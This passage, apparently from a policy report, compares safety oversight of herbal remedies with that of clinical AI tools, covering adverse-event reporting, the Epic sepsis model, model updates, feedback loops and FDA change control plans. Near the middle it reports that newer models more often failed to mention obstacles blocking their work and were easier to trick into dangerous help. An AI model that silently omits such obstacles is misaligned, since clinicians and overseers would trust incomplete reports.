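Taiwan's public insurance records later made it possible to measure possible exposure to the acid across a whole population. The insurance covered more than 96% of residents, paid for many herbal products and recorded each prescription. *Prescription profile of potentially aristolochic acid containing Chinese herbal products* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2008) examined the records of 200,000 randomly chosen people. Between 1997 and November 2003, 39% of them received at least one product that might have contained the acid, either as an ingredient or because suppliers sometimes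 substituted one herb for another. Taiwan banned five of the herbs on 4 November 2003. In 2004, 19 practitioners still prescribed banned herbs to 25 people in the sample, which implies about 2,760 patients nationwide.

In *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma*, Jhuang, Chiu and colleagues (2023) linked the insurance records to Taiwan's cancer registry. They estimated how much aristolochic acid each of about 750,000 people aged 40 to 79 had taken between 2000 and 2005, and followed them until 2016. Compared with people who had taken 1 mg or less, those who had taken up to 150 mg were 1.5 times as likely to develop cancer of the upper urinary tract, and those who had taken more than 150 mg were 2.2 times as likely. The analysis did not adjust for smoking, but the risk rose with the dose, as one would expect if the herbs were responsible.

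About 13 in 10,000 people in the lowest-dose group developed the cancer during the follow-up, against 28 in 10,000 in the highest. A herbalist with 100 heavily exposed patients would most likely have seen no cases. In most of the middle-aged groups, the extra risk began to fall only seven to nine years after the ban. Jhuang, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction in the Incidence of Urological Cancers after the Ban*, found that the national bladder cancer rate followed a similar course, rising by 7% a year until 2000 and falling by 3.5% a year after 2008. A change in how tumours were coded in 2007 may account for part of the fall.

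The insurance scheme had spread exposure to a carcinogen by paying for the herbs, but it also created the records that researchers used to measure the result. The warning came from doctors in Brussels rather than from these records. The doctors had already identified the plant, so researchers knew what to look for. Some products containing it remain in use although the danger is well known. *Unveiling correlations between aristolochic acids and liver cancer*, published in 2024, lists 47 registered Chinese medicines that contain aristolochia.

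### Reports and recalls of AI devices

In the United States, reports of harm from medical devices go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may also submit reports. Each report names the device and the type of event and describes what happened, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

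The totals are hard to interpret even for devices that fail in obvious ways. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) uses 8,617 reports about catheters that remove blood clots, including 2,806 in which the device broke or came loose. MAUDE does not record how many procedures doctors performed, and some manufacturers report more readily than others. A high count for one company may therefore reflect a bad product, a large market or diligent reporting. *MADE* (2026), a collection of MAUDE reports for training software, cautions that nobody has extensively validated them and that some of their labels come from manufacturers, who have an interest in the outcome.

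Staff can see that a catheter has broken, but they may never learn that software gave bad advice. For example, a program might give a mammogram a low risk score, so that only one radiologist reads it, and the woman is diagnosed with cancer 18 months later, possibly at another hospital. Radiologists also miss cancers without software, so to attribute the missed cancer to the program, somebody would have to find the old scan, see that the tumour was visible on it, look up the score and judge that a second radiologist would have noticed it.

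A tool's bad advice also tends to go unreported because the clinician makes the final decision. If a doctor spots the error and ignores the advice, the patient comes to no harm and there seems to be nothing to report. If the doctor follows it, the record shows that the doctor chose the wrong treatment. If staff recognised half of the harms that a tool causes, traced a fifth of those to the tool and reported a tenth of the ones they traced, only one harm in 100 would reach the FDA. The manufacturer's duty to report does not apply to software that falls outside the device rules, including much decision support.

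*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%), a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. A recalled product may stay in use, because recalls include corrections as well as removals, and for software a correction can be an update. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found few AI devices that had formally left the market. Software design flaws cause a substantial share of the recalls, according to earlier research summarised in *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026).

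The 2026 study also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices in the earlier count had reported a clinical performance study. Both results fit the idea that poorly tested tools fail more often, though companies that publish little may also differ in other ways. The low recall rate does not show that AI devices are safe, since a company is unlikely to recall a tool whose mistakes nobody has noticed. Outcome trials could find such mistakes, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows how rare they are.

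### The test of Epic's sepsis model

A study, rather than incident reports, revealed the weakness of the first Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when University of Michigan researchers published the study in June 2021. The model had missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised many false alarms. A doctor treating one of the missed patients would have seen a late diagnosis, which happens in every hospital. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes.

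Epic disputed the Michigan study's methods. It released the more accurate version 2 in 2022 but did not withdraw version 1, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using four years after the study. A hospital that has tested its own threshold might sensibly keep version 1, given the results of the Cleveland trial. There is no public record of how many of these organisations have tested their thresholds, and nobody was responsible for asking them.

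### Withdrawal

France's public insurance had covered homeopathic products since 1984, without the assessment that other medicines had to pass. In 2018, after 124 health professionals attacked homeopathy in an open letter, the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, asked the national health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), to assess them. HAS examined nearly 1,200 products and advised in June 2019 that the insurance stop paying for them, because it found too little evidence that they worked. It also found no evidence that homeopathy keeps people from taking stronger drugs, which was one of its supporters' main arguments.

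In January 2020 the French government cut public insurance cover for homeopathic products from 30% of the price to 15%, and a year later it ended the cover. It did so even though more than a million people signed a petition to keep the cover and Boiron, the largest manufacturer, announced 646 job cuts in France. France did not ban the products, so people can still buy them with their own money. The saving was small, as homeopathy had cost the insurance about €127 million in 2018, well under 1% of its spending on medicines.

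France kept to its decision and Switzerland did not, partly because Swiss campaigners could force a national vote. The French procedure also helped, because one body assessed every product against the same standard and the cut came in two steps. The insurance also had a single list, so one decision applied to the whole country. The United States has no such list for hospital software. Each hospital signs its own contract and has to find out for itself whether a tool has failed elsewhere. The weakness of the French system was that 34 years passed before a minister asked for the assessment.

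An AI tool can be withdrawn much faster. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that led users through a course on preventing eating disorders. A randomised trial of 700 women had found that the original version reduced worries about weight and shape. In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose one to two pounds a week, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline almost immediately. The company that ran Tessa had added a generative AI feature to the originally scripted program, and the charity said it had never been told.

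Tessa was easy to withdraw because a single organisation offered it and anyone who read its advice could see what was wrong. An error in a sepsis score is harder to notice, because a score of 12 looks ordinary even when it should have been 40.

### Where AI is weaker and where it is stronger

AI is at a disadvantage in the early steps of warning patients and recognising and reporting harm. No general rule requires vendors or hospitals to tell patients that an AI tool is unproven, whereas the EU requires this for herbal remedies. The tool's mistakes are harder to recognise than a rash or an upset stomach, and the system for reporting them does not cover much of the software. The difference is smaller for delayed harms, because herbalists were no better at connecting a remedy with a cancer that appeared years later.

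Software has an advantage over herbal medicine because its use can be logged. Taiwanese researchers had to estimate each patient's dose of aristolochic acid from prescriptions and average concentrations, and they could not count herbs that people bought for themselves. A hospital with complete logs knows which patients were exposed to a faulty AI tool. It can also run a suspect version again on old cases to see which answers were wrong, which is not possible with a course of a herbal remedy such as Portland's Powders.

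Suppose a sepsis alert makes staff less watchful over patients who do not trigger it, and the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics late rises from 10% to 12%. Nobody on a ward would notice the increase, but a hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing about 3,800 sepsis patients treated with the alerts to as many treated without them. A hospital group with 200,000 visits a year, 4% of them involving sepsis, sees enough sepsis patients for this comparison within a year, but it would need to withhold the alerts from a comparable group of patients.

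A hospital should log which version of an AI tool ran, what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next. After one of the deaths in the first Penda study, it was unclear whether the clinician had seen AI Consult's red alerts. The hospital should also link these logs to the patient's later diagnoses, including those made elsewhere. When clinicians consult a chatbot on their own phones, the hospital has no record of it.

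An AI tool is also technically easier to withdraw than a herb. Taiwanese practitioners went on prescribing banned herbs for months, but a hospital can turn off an alert for everyone at once. The University of Michigan's hospital did this in April 2020, when patients with COVID-19 were setting off too many of Epic's sepsis alerts. If a hospital has good logs, it can then contact every patient whose scan was analyzed by a faulty version of a tool and offer a second reading. Most people who sold aristolochia could not have contacted everyone who took it.

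## How changes to a tool outdate the evidence for it

A hospital that uses its logs to trace the patients affected by a faulty version of an AI tool may also find that no version stayed in use long enough for anyone to learn whether it was safe. That is a problem for the last premise of the argument from precedent, that AI tools remain similar to remedies as the tools change. A trial of a herb still applies to next year's harvest if the plants are much the same, but a trial of an AI tool applies to next year's version only if the new version makes roughly the same mistakes, or fewer.

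### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Place in clinical products in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool learns from new patients during use | A predictor adjusts its own weights after each discharge | Mainly research |
| The maker releases a new version | Epic replaces version 1 of its sepsis model with version 2 | Common |
| The maker replaces the underlying language model | An assistant moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | Common in assistants |
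| Someone edits the instructions or reference documents | Penda adds local guidelines to AI Consult | Common in assistants |
| The tool rewrites its own memory or instructions | An assistant stores notes from past cases and consults them later | Mainly research |
| Patients, practice or data change (drift) | COVID-19 patients fill the wards | Possible with any tool |

Tools that learn during use are rare outside research, partly because of regulators. China does not allow medical devices to keep learning during use and requires them to give the same result for the same input, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked tools. EU law has no explicit procedure for approving a device that changes itself, and *Data-driven medical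 devices and the EU MDR* suggests that makers may lock their products for that reason.

New versions of locked tools are common. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June. Twelve of them came through a shortened application for changes to a maker's own cleared device. Some changes affected the software's output or which patients it was for. The total number of changes is higher because many smaller updates need no application.

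The language model in an assistant can change while the product's name and screens stay the same. OpenAI launched a product for hospitals with GPT-5.2 in January 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). By November, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2. The first Penda study tested AI Consult running on GPT-4o, which is older than both.

An assistant's behaviour also depends on the software and data around its model. HealthBench Professional is a set of difficult tasks from clinicians' work that OpenAI uses to test its models. According to an abstract on Wizwand, GPT-5.4 scored higher on it inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own. An assistant that searches a database of medical papers can change its advice when somebody publishes a new one, so it is a self-updating tool even if its model is locked. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticises the EU's proposal for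 not addressing such systems, which are common in medical research and moving toward clinical use.

New reference documents may change an assistant's answers less than its users expect. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated guidelines, drawing on a collection of 1,709 revised recommendations. Even the strongest model's rate of recognising revisions was 20 percentage points higher than its rate of fully applying them. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 91% of its answers and fully applied it in 59%. A hospital that loads a new dosing guideline into an assistant therefore has to check that the doses in the assistant's answers have changed.

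Drift affects language models too. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that language models scored lower, on average, on medical questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. Those models are now old, but any locked model falls behind as medicine changes. Medical definitions also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, notes that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, so the definition of the outcome could have changed partway through a trial running at the time.

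### Why herbal batches are a different problem

A defender of the precedent can object that remedies vary as well. The amount of an active compound in a plant depends on the soil, the weather, the time of harvest and how long it was stored. Suppliers also confuse species or substitute one for another. If health systems can accept that variation, they should perhaps be able to accept software updates.

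Pharmacopoeias address the variation with tests of identity and purity. An entry typically describes how to confirm the species by examining the plant under a microscope and separating its chemical components. It also sets limits on contaminants such as heavy metals and pesticides, and often a minimum amount of some characteristic compound. Such a chemical test could have found aristolochic acid in the Brussels slimming pills before anyone took them.

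None of these tests measures what the herb does to patients. They work because the same compounds at the same dose should have roughly the same effect, so a batch chemically close to the standard should act like it. This reasoning is weaker when nobody knows which compound is responsible for the effect, because a batch could contain enough of the characteristic compound but too little of whatever helps patients.

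Software is much easier to identify than a batch of dried roots. Anyone who has the program file can compute a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Two hospitals with the same checksum have the same program. A different checksum doesn't show how much the program's behaviour has changed, because correcting one line can alter every score and rewriting the whole program can alter none. A version number identifies the program a study tested, but a hospital has to test the next version to learn how it behaves.

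A language model's name identifies it less precisely than a checksum would. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version, under the same name, in two other products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, reports a score of 54.0 on HealthBench Professional for the August version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists 60.5 for "gpt-5.6-sol" without specifying the July or August version. The scores may differ because of the version, how long the model reasoned before answering, or both. A hospital can't use a checksum to identify the version, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers.

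The changes also differ in purpose. A herbal manufacturer wants each batch to match the last, and can use the pharmacopoeia's standard to reject those that don't. A software company releases a new version to change how the product behaves, which is more like selling a new recipe under an old brand name. Under the EU's traditional-use rules, a company could not rely on the old recipe's thirty years of use if the active ingredients had changed.

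### What new versions have done

Updates to language models have mostly improved their medical answers. GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* dates to March 2026, scored 32.9 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, scored 38.4, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0. OpenAI also found that the August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Patients at a hospital that refused all updates would have missed these improvements.

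The same update did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of self-harm conversations, in which simulated users try over many turns to draw out unsafe replies. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. A psychiatric service therefore had a reason to delay the update, even if a general practice could reasonably have adopted it at once.

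Newer models can also score lower on health overall. Vellum, a software company, lists HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for the later Fable 5.1. The test deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above a set length, so answers about 1,500 characters longer could explain the whole drop. Errors in testing can shift scores by about as much as real changes in a model. Vellum lists a score of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI issued a corrected score of 64.7 after finding that a test had been misconfigured.

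OpenAI's November 2026 release brought both improvements and setbacks that could affect clinical work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces and similar results on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into giving dangerous help, and adjusted when they refuse, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

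A medical assistant could also fail to mention obstacles, although these tests were not clinical. If it couldn't open a laboratory report, it might summarise the rest of the record without saying so, and a doctor would read the summary as complete. OpenAI substantially reduced such omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A company that builds a medical assistant on the same model would have to write and test its own instructions.

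Average scores also don't show which answers changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared older and newer models on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong. No single measure, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would become wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how much an update broke. Neither study was about patient care, but both suggest that hospitals should test a new model with the instructions they use.

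Rewriting a tool's instructions can also outdate the evidence for it. *MedSkill-E$^{2}$* (2026) revised the written guides that medical AI agents follow. Across three models, the revisions corrected 117 answers and made five correct ones wrong. On 13 tasks that involved screening clinical studies, GLM-5.2 rose from 4 correct answers to 13 and GPT-5.5 from 7 to 13, but Atria-Dawn-Preview fell from 10 to 8. The revision corrected one of Atria's answers and made three correct ones wrong, several of them about whether a study's design made it eligible. Thirteen tasks are too few to prove that the revised guide was worse for Atria, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that an improvement with one model will carry over to another.

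### How many patients a new version needs

Suppose serious errors occur in 2% of patients treated with the current version of a tool, and a hospital wants to know whether a new version has raised that to 3%. It assigns patients at random to the old version or the new one. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,820 patients per group.

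At 500 patients a week in each group, the hospital needs nearly eight weeks. If the maker releases a version every month, each group has only about 2,000 patients when the next one arrives, which gives the hospital a 53% chance of detecting the rise. With that many patients, a version would have to raise the error rate to about 3.4% for the hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller increases would often go unnoticed, and the hospital would have to start again with the next version.

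Monthly releases are plausible, since ChatGPT got new or updated everyday models in March, May, June and August 2026. The calculation also understates the time a hospital would need, because it assumes that errors come to light immediately. Follow-up would add two weeks if it were as long as in Penda's trial, and up to two years if it were as long as in the Swedish mammography trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a trial lasting a year or more may report on a model that is already outdated. A short product life also lowers the value of the research, as the prescription example showed.

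Ten such hospitals could finish the test in less than a week by combining their patients' data, if the tool behaves the same way in all of them. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model differs between hospitals, so a combined result could hide a copy that performs badly at one of them.

Running both versions on the same stored cases takes fewer cases and exposes no patient to the new version. Suppose the new version introduces errors in 1.5% of cases and corrects old ones in 0.5%, so the total again rises from 2% to 3%. The hospital then needs about 1,570 cases, because both versions are tested on every case. If the new version corrected every old error and made entirely new ones, the hospital would need about 3,920. Someone still has to decide which answers contain serious errors. For an assistant, that can take a large panel of physicians, as it did in the first Penda study.

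Stored cases can show whether the tool's output got worse, but not how clinicians respond to it. Some of the earlier evidence about their response may still apply, such as the Cleveland trial's finding that alerts led clinicians to give antibiotics sooner. The benefit of early antibiotics does not depend on the software. If a new version raises about as many alerts, on the same screen and with similar accuracy, the hospital can reasonably expect a similar response. But if it raises twice as many, staff may begin to ignore them, and the hospital would need to study the response again.

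A hospital can slow the pace by skipping releases. If it installed two versions a year instead of twelve, an eight-week test would leave about four months to use the results before the next version. Patients would wait longer for improvements, though, and the hospital would still have to install security fixes promptly. A predetermined change control plan, which authorises changes in advance, can spare the maker an application, but it does not shorten the test.

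### Predictions that change their own training data

Testing each version is harder still when the tool's success alters the records. Suppose a sepsis predictor flags a patient, the staff give antibiotics early, and the patient recovers without developing sepsis. The hospital's database now contains a patient who had the warning signs but no sepsis. If the maker retrains the predictor on such records, the new version will underestimate the danger of those signs.

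Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain pattern of test results would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. A predictor trained on older records scores these patients at 30%, above its alert threshold of 20%, so staff treat them early. Over the next year, only 15% of such patients develop sepsis. A new version trained only on that year's records scores them at 15% and raises no alert. Staff stop treating them early, and the rate returns to 30%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this danger as "updating away useful signals".

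Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a predictor a victim of its own success when its warnings help clinicians prevent the outcome it predicts. Even without retraining, it appears to exaggerate the risk, because the patients it flags do better than predicted. A committee that compared its scores with outcomes might therefore withdraw a tool that was helping patients.

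Feedback can also make a bad prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of heart-lung support to anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%, as predicted by a model. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. He doesn't get the treatment and dies, as do others like him. The retrained model puts survival for such patients at 0%. It looks more accurate, although some of the patients might have lived with the treatment.

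Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used intensive care records from Boston and New York to simulate how using an AI tool can diminish its validity. In one experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict deaths. To simulate a hospital using the model in the next period, they changed a set share of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

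With only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths prevented, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Vaid and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. At that setting, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, meaning that 73 of every 100 survivors would have triggered a false alarm instead of 56. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. The version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023 reported a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

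The size of the fall depends on an assumption unrelated to successful treatment. To represent neglect by staff who trusted the model, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly rated as low-risk. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, preventing 5% of the 90 predicted deaths saves four or five people, while neglect kills about four of the 396 unflagged patients who would have survived. Those extra deaths are very hard to predict because the patients looked well, so much of the fall at the lowest setting could come from neglect. The mechanism is real, but the simulation is not a reliable guide to how many points a hospital would lose each time it retrains a model.

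In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict deaths. Of 1,074 deaths, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct alerts prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%. Something similar could happen with Epic's version 2, which trains on a hospital's past records. If the hospital used version 1, some of those records describe patients who were treated earlier because of its alerts.

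*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that feedback loops can arise even when a person checks every score before acting, because the treatment changes the outcome no matter who decides to give it. Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, or leaving them out of the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance, and leaving patients out removes many of the sickest ones.

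*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes more recent experiments in which a model accounts for how its own prediction may influence the result. This could improve accuracy dramatically, but the researchers could also use the same model to steer outcomes toward a chosen result by changing the rule for acting on its predictions. In medicine, somebody would have to make sure that the chosen result was the patient's recovery rather than a correct forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate how a patient would fare under each available treatment. Ideally, these models use data from randomised trials, because with ordinary records they depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

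The simplest protection is to hide the alerts in a random sample of visits. If a hospital group with 8,000 sepsis cases a year hid them in 5% of visits, it would have about 400 cases a year that the alerts had not influenced. That is enough to estimate the share of cases a new version would catch to within about five percentage points. Once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, however, hiding them would deprive some of those 400 patients of their best chance of survival. The group would then have to rely on the trial's data and on careful records of who was treated because of an alert.

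## Rules and tests for approving updates

A hospital that ran a full trial of every new version of an AI tool would often get the result after the next version had arrived. Regulators have therefore begun to approve some changes in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects and sets the test that each new version has to pass. If a version passes, the maker can release it without applying again. This saves time but moves the decision on each version from the regulator to the maker, which makes the choice of test important. Updates can each pass a test that looks sensible and together leave the tool worse than it was at the start.

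### The American change control plan

The US Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law on 29 December 2022. These plans cover changes that would otherwise need a new application, such as those that could significantly affect a device's safety. The FDA's current guidance for makers, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. The agency reviews the plan together with the device's application and expects it to include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

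The FDA wants the description to list a few specific, testable changes. These may include retraining the model on data from more patients, accepting images from a new make of scanner, or improving the tool for a subgroup of its original patients. The maker also states how often it expects to make changes, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

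The protocol explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. Developers should have no access to the test cases, because a team that knows them can unintentionally tune the model to them. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The maker can't release a version that fails, but may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception needs scrutiny, because a bad version with a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

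In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Suppose one change lets a tool that reads scans for cancer accept blurrier images, and another raises the score at which it flags a patient. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they could make the tool miss many more cancers.

A plan can't change what the device is for. The maker of a program that finds lung tumours could not use its plan to start detecting strokes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a maker that follows its plan exactly only has to record the change in its own quality system. If the change is not listed in the plan, or the maker departs from the protocol, the ordinary rules apply and the maker usually needs a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally unlawful, and the FDA can seize the product or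 ask a court to stop the sales.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring with no known cause, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the program's maker used a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The maker also checked subgroups of patients to confirm that the new version was not worse than the previous one by more than a set margin. The overall targets stay fixed across updates, but if each subgroup check compares the new version only with the one before it, the program could become steadily worse for one group of patients over many updates while still meeting those targets.

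Most experience with AI devices predates these plans or does not involve them. Of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, 637 date from before 2023, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, so at most 977 (61%) can have included a plan under the new law. The real number is almost certainly much lower, because plans are optional.

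### Rules in the UK and the EU

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Makers must report a significant change or have the device reassessed, but the guidance on what counts as significant is old and scattered, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). A draft law published in 2026 would formally provide for change control plans, but only for devices overseen by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. This would exclude the lowest-risk class of device, which includes some AI tools. Many people in the field want broader reform. When a national commission asked whether the current framework was sufficient, 73% of the 761 respondents said it was not, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*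 (2026).

EU device law generally requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. The AI Act has a provision closer to the American plan. When a high-risk tool keeps learning after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the maker described it in the original documentation and it was part of the first assessment. The Act's duties for medical AI do not begin until August 2028. A forum of device regulators from several countries has agreed principles for plans like the American one, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, so national rules may become more alike.

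### Whether a learning tool or a language model can fit

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software makes the changes itself, and suggests that makers set limits on how far the tool may change. Some self-updating tools could easily fit this approach. If a sepsis predictor adjusts only its alert threshold, and only between 15 and 25, the maker can test all 11 whole-number settings before the tool reaches a hospital.

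A predictor that adjusted its weights after every discharge would be much harder to accommodate, because each adjustment would create a new version that needed testing on cases outside its training data. The maker could instead let the model learn in the background and, every three months, release the updated version if it passed an automatic test. Continual learning would be acceptable under this plan mainly because patients would get only locked versions that had passed the test.

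A company that builds an assistant on another company's general-purpose language model can't list the changes that next year's model will bring, but it can specify the test that any replacement must pass. NHS England tried this with Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts discharge summaries, as part of the AI Airlock. This is an MHRA programme in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products. The programme chose seven products from 51 applications for its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026.

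The trial plan for Safe Summarisation covered changes to the instructions, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each kind of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human approval. The MHRA reports that a change of model could count as minor or major depending on whether the new model came from the same family and whether it reasoned differently. The distinction is sensible, but two models from the same family can still make different mistakes, so the maker has to run the test either way.

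This approach depends on the tool staying within its intended purpose. TORTUS, another product in the Airlock, listens to consultations and writes the notes. About 39% of notes from real consultations showed signs of output beyond that purpose when its safeguards were off, compared with 20% when they were on. A plan that assumes a fixed purpose would therefore rely on safeguards that only about halve the problem. For an assistant that answers any medical question, nobody could draw up a complete list of what to test.

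American policy on approving updates is unsettled. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to seek views on how to assess generative AI devices before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported grading devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A plan could reasonably allow more changes to a tool whose summaries a doctor checks line by line than to one that renews prescriptions by itself.

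### How repeated approval can make a tool worse

If a non-inferiority test always compares an update with the latest version, the losses it allows can add up. Suppose a tool starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each version may be one percentage point worse than the last. Ten updates can lower sensitivity to 80%, even though nobody approved a drop of more than one point. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug research, where a slightly worse drug can become the standard for judging the next one.

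Tests also make mistakes. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, ten independent tests of bad updates will pass at least one with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. The danger is greater for software than for drugs because a company can propose a new version every month.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to a tool judged on sensitivity and specificity. To be acceptable, a version had to be better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next version did the reverse. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before it, but any two consecutive updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the test compared each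 version only with the latest approved one, nearly nine updates passed on average, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to about 72%.

A company could produce such a series without bad intentions. It might simplify the model to make it cheaper to run, or keep adjusting it to fit the same training data.

### A fixed reference

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original. In the same simulation, this kept both measures at about 78%. In a hypothetical FDA example, the maker of an intensive-care monitor wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms, but the monitor's sensitivity has to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

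But a fixed reference protects only the original level of performance. Feng and colleagues also simulated a tool that began at about 70% on both measures. The proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better. When new versions were compared only with the original, the tool ended at about 75%, because even a poor version compared well with the weak original. When each new version had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, the tool ended at about 80%. Comparing only with the latest version happened to work just as well in this simulation.

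The FDA advises comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, but a tool can pass both comparisons and still lose earlier improvements. Suppose sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% over several updates and then falls by a point with each new one. With a margin of one point, every version down to 79% passes both comparisons. To prevent this, the maker also needs to compare each update with the best version so far.

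### A limited total error allowance

The other remedy is to limit the chance of error across all the tests. If the limit for ten tests is 5%, each may have only a 0.5% chance of passing a bad update. The chance that at least one bad update passes then falls from 40% to just under 5%.

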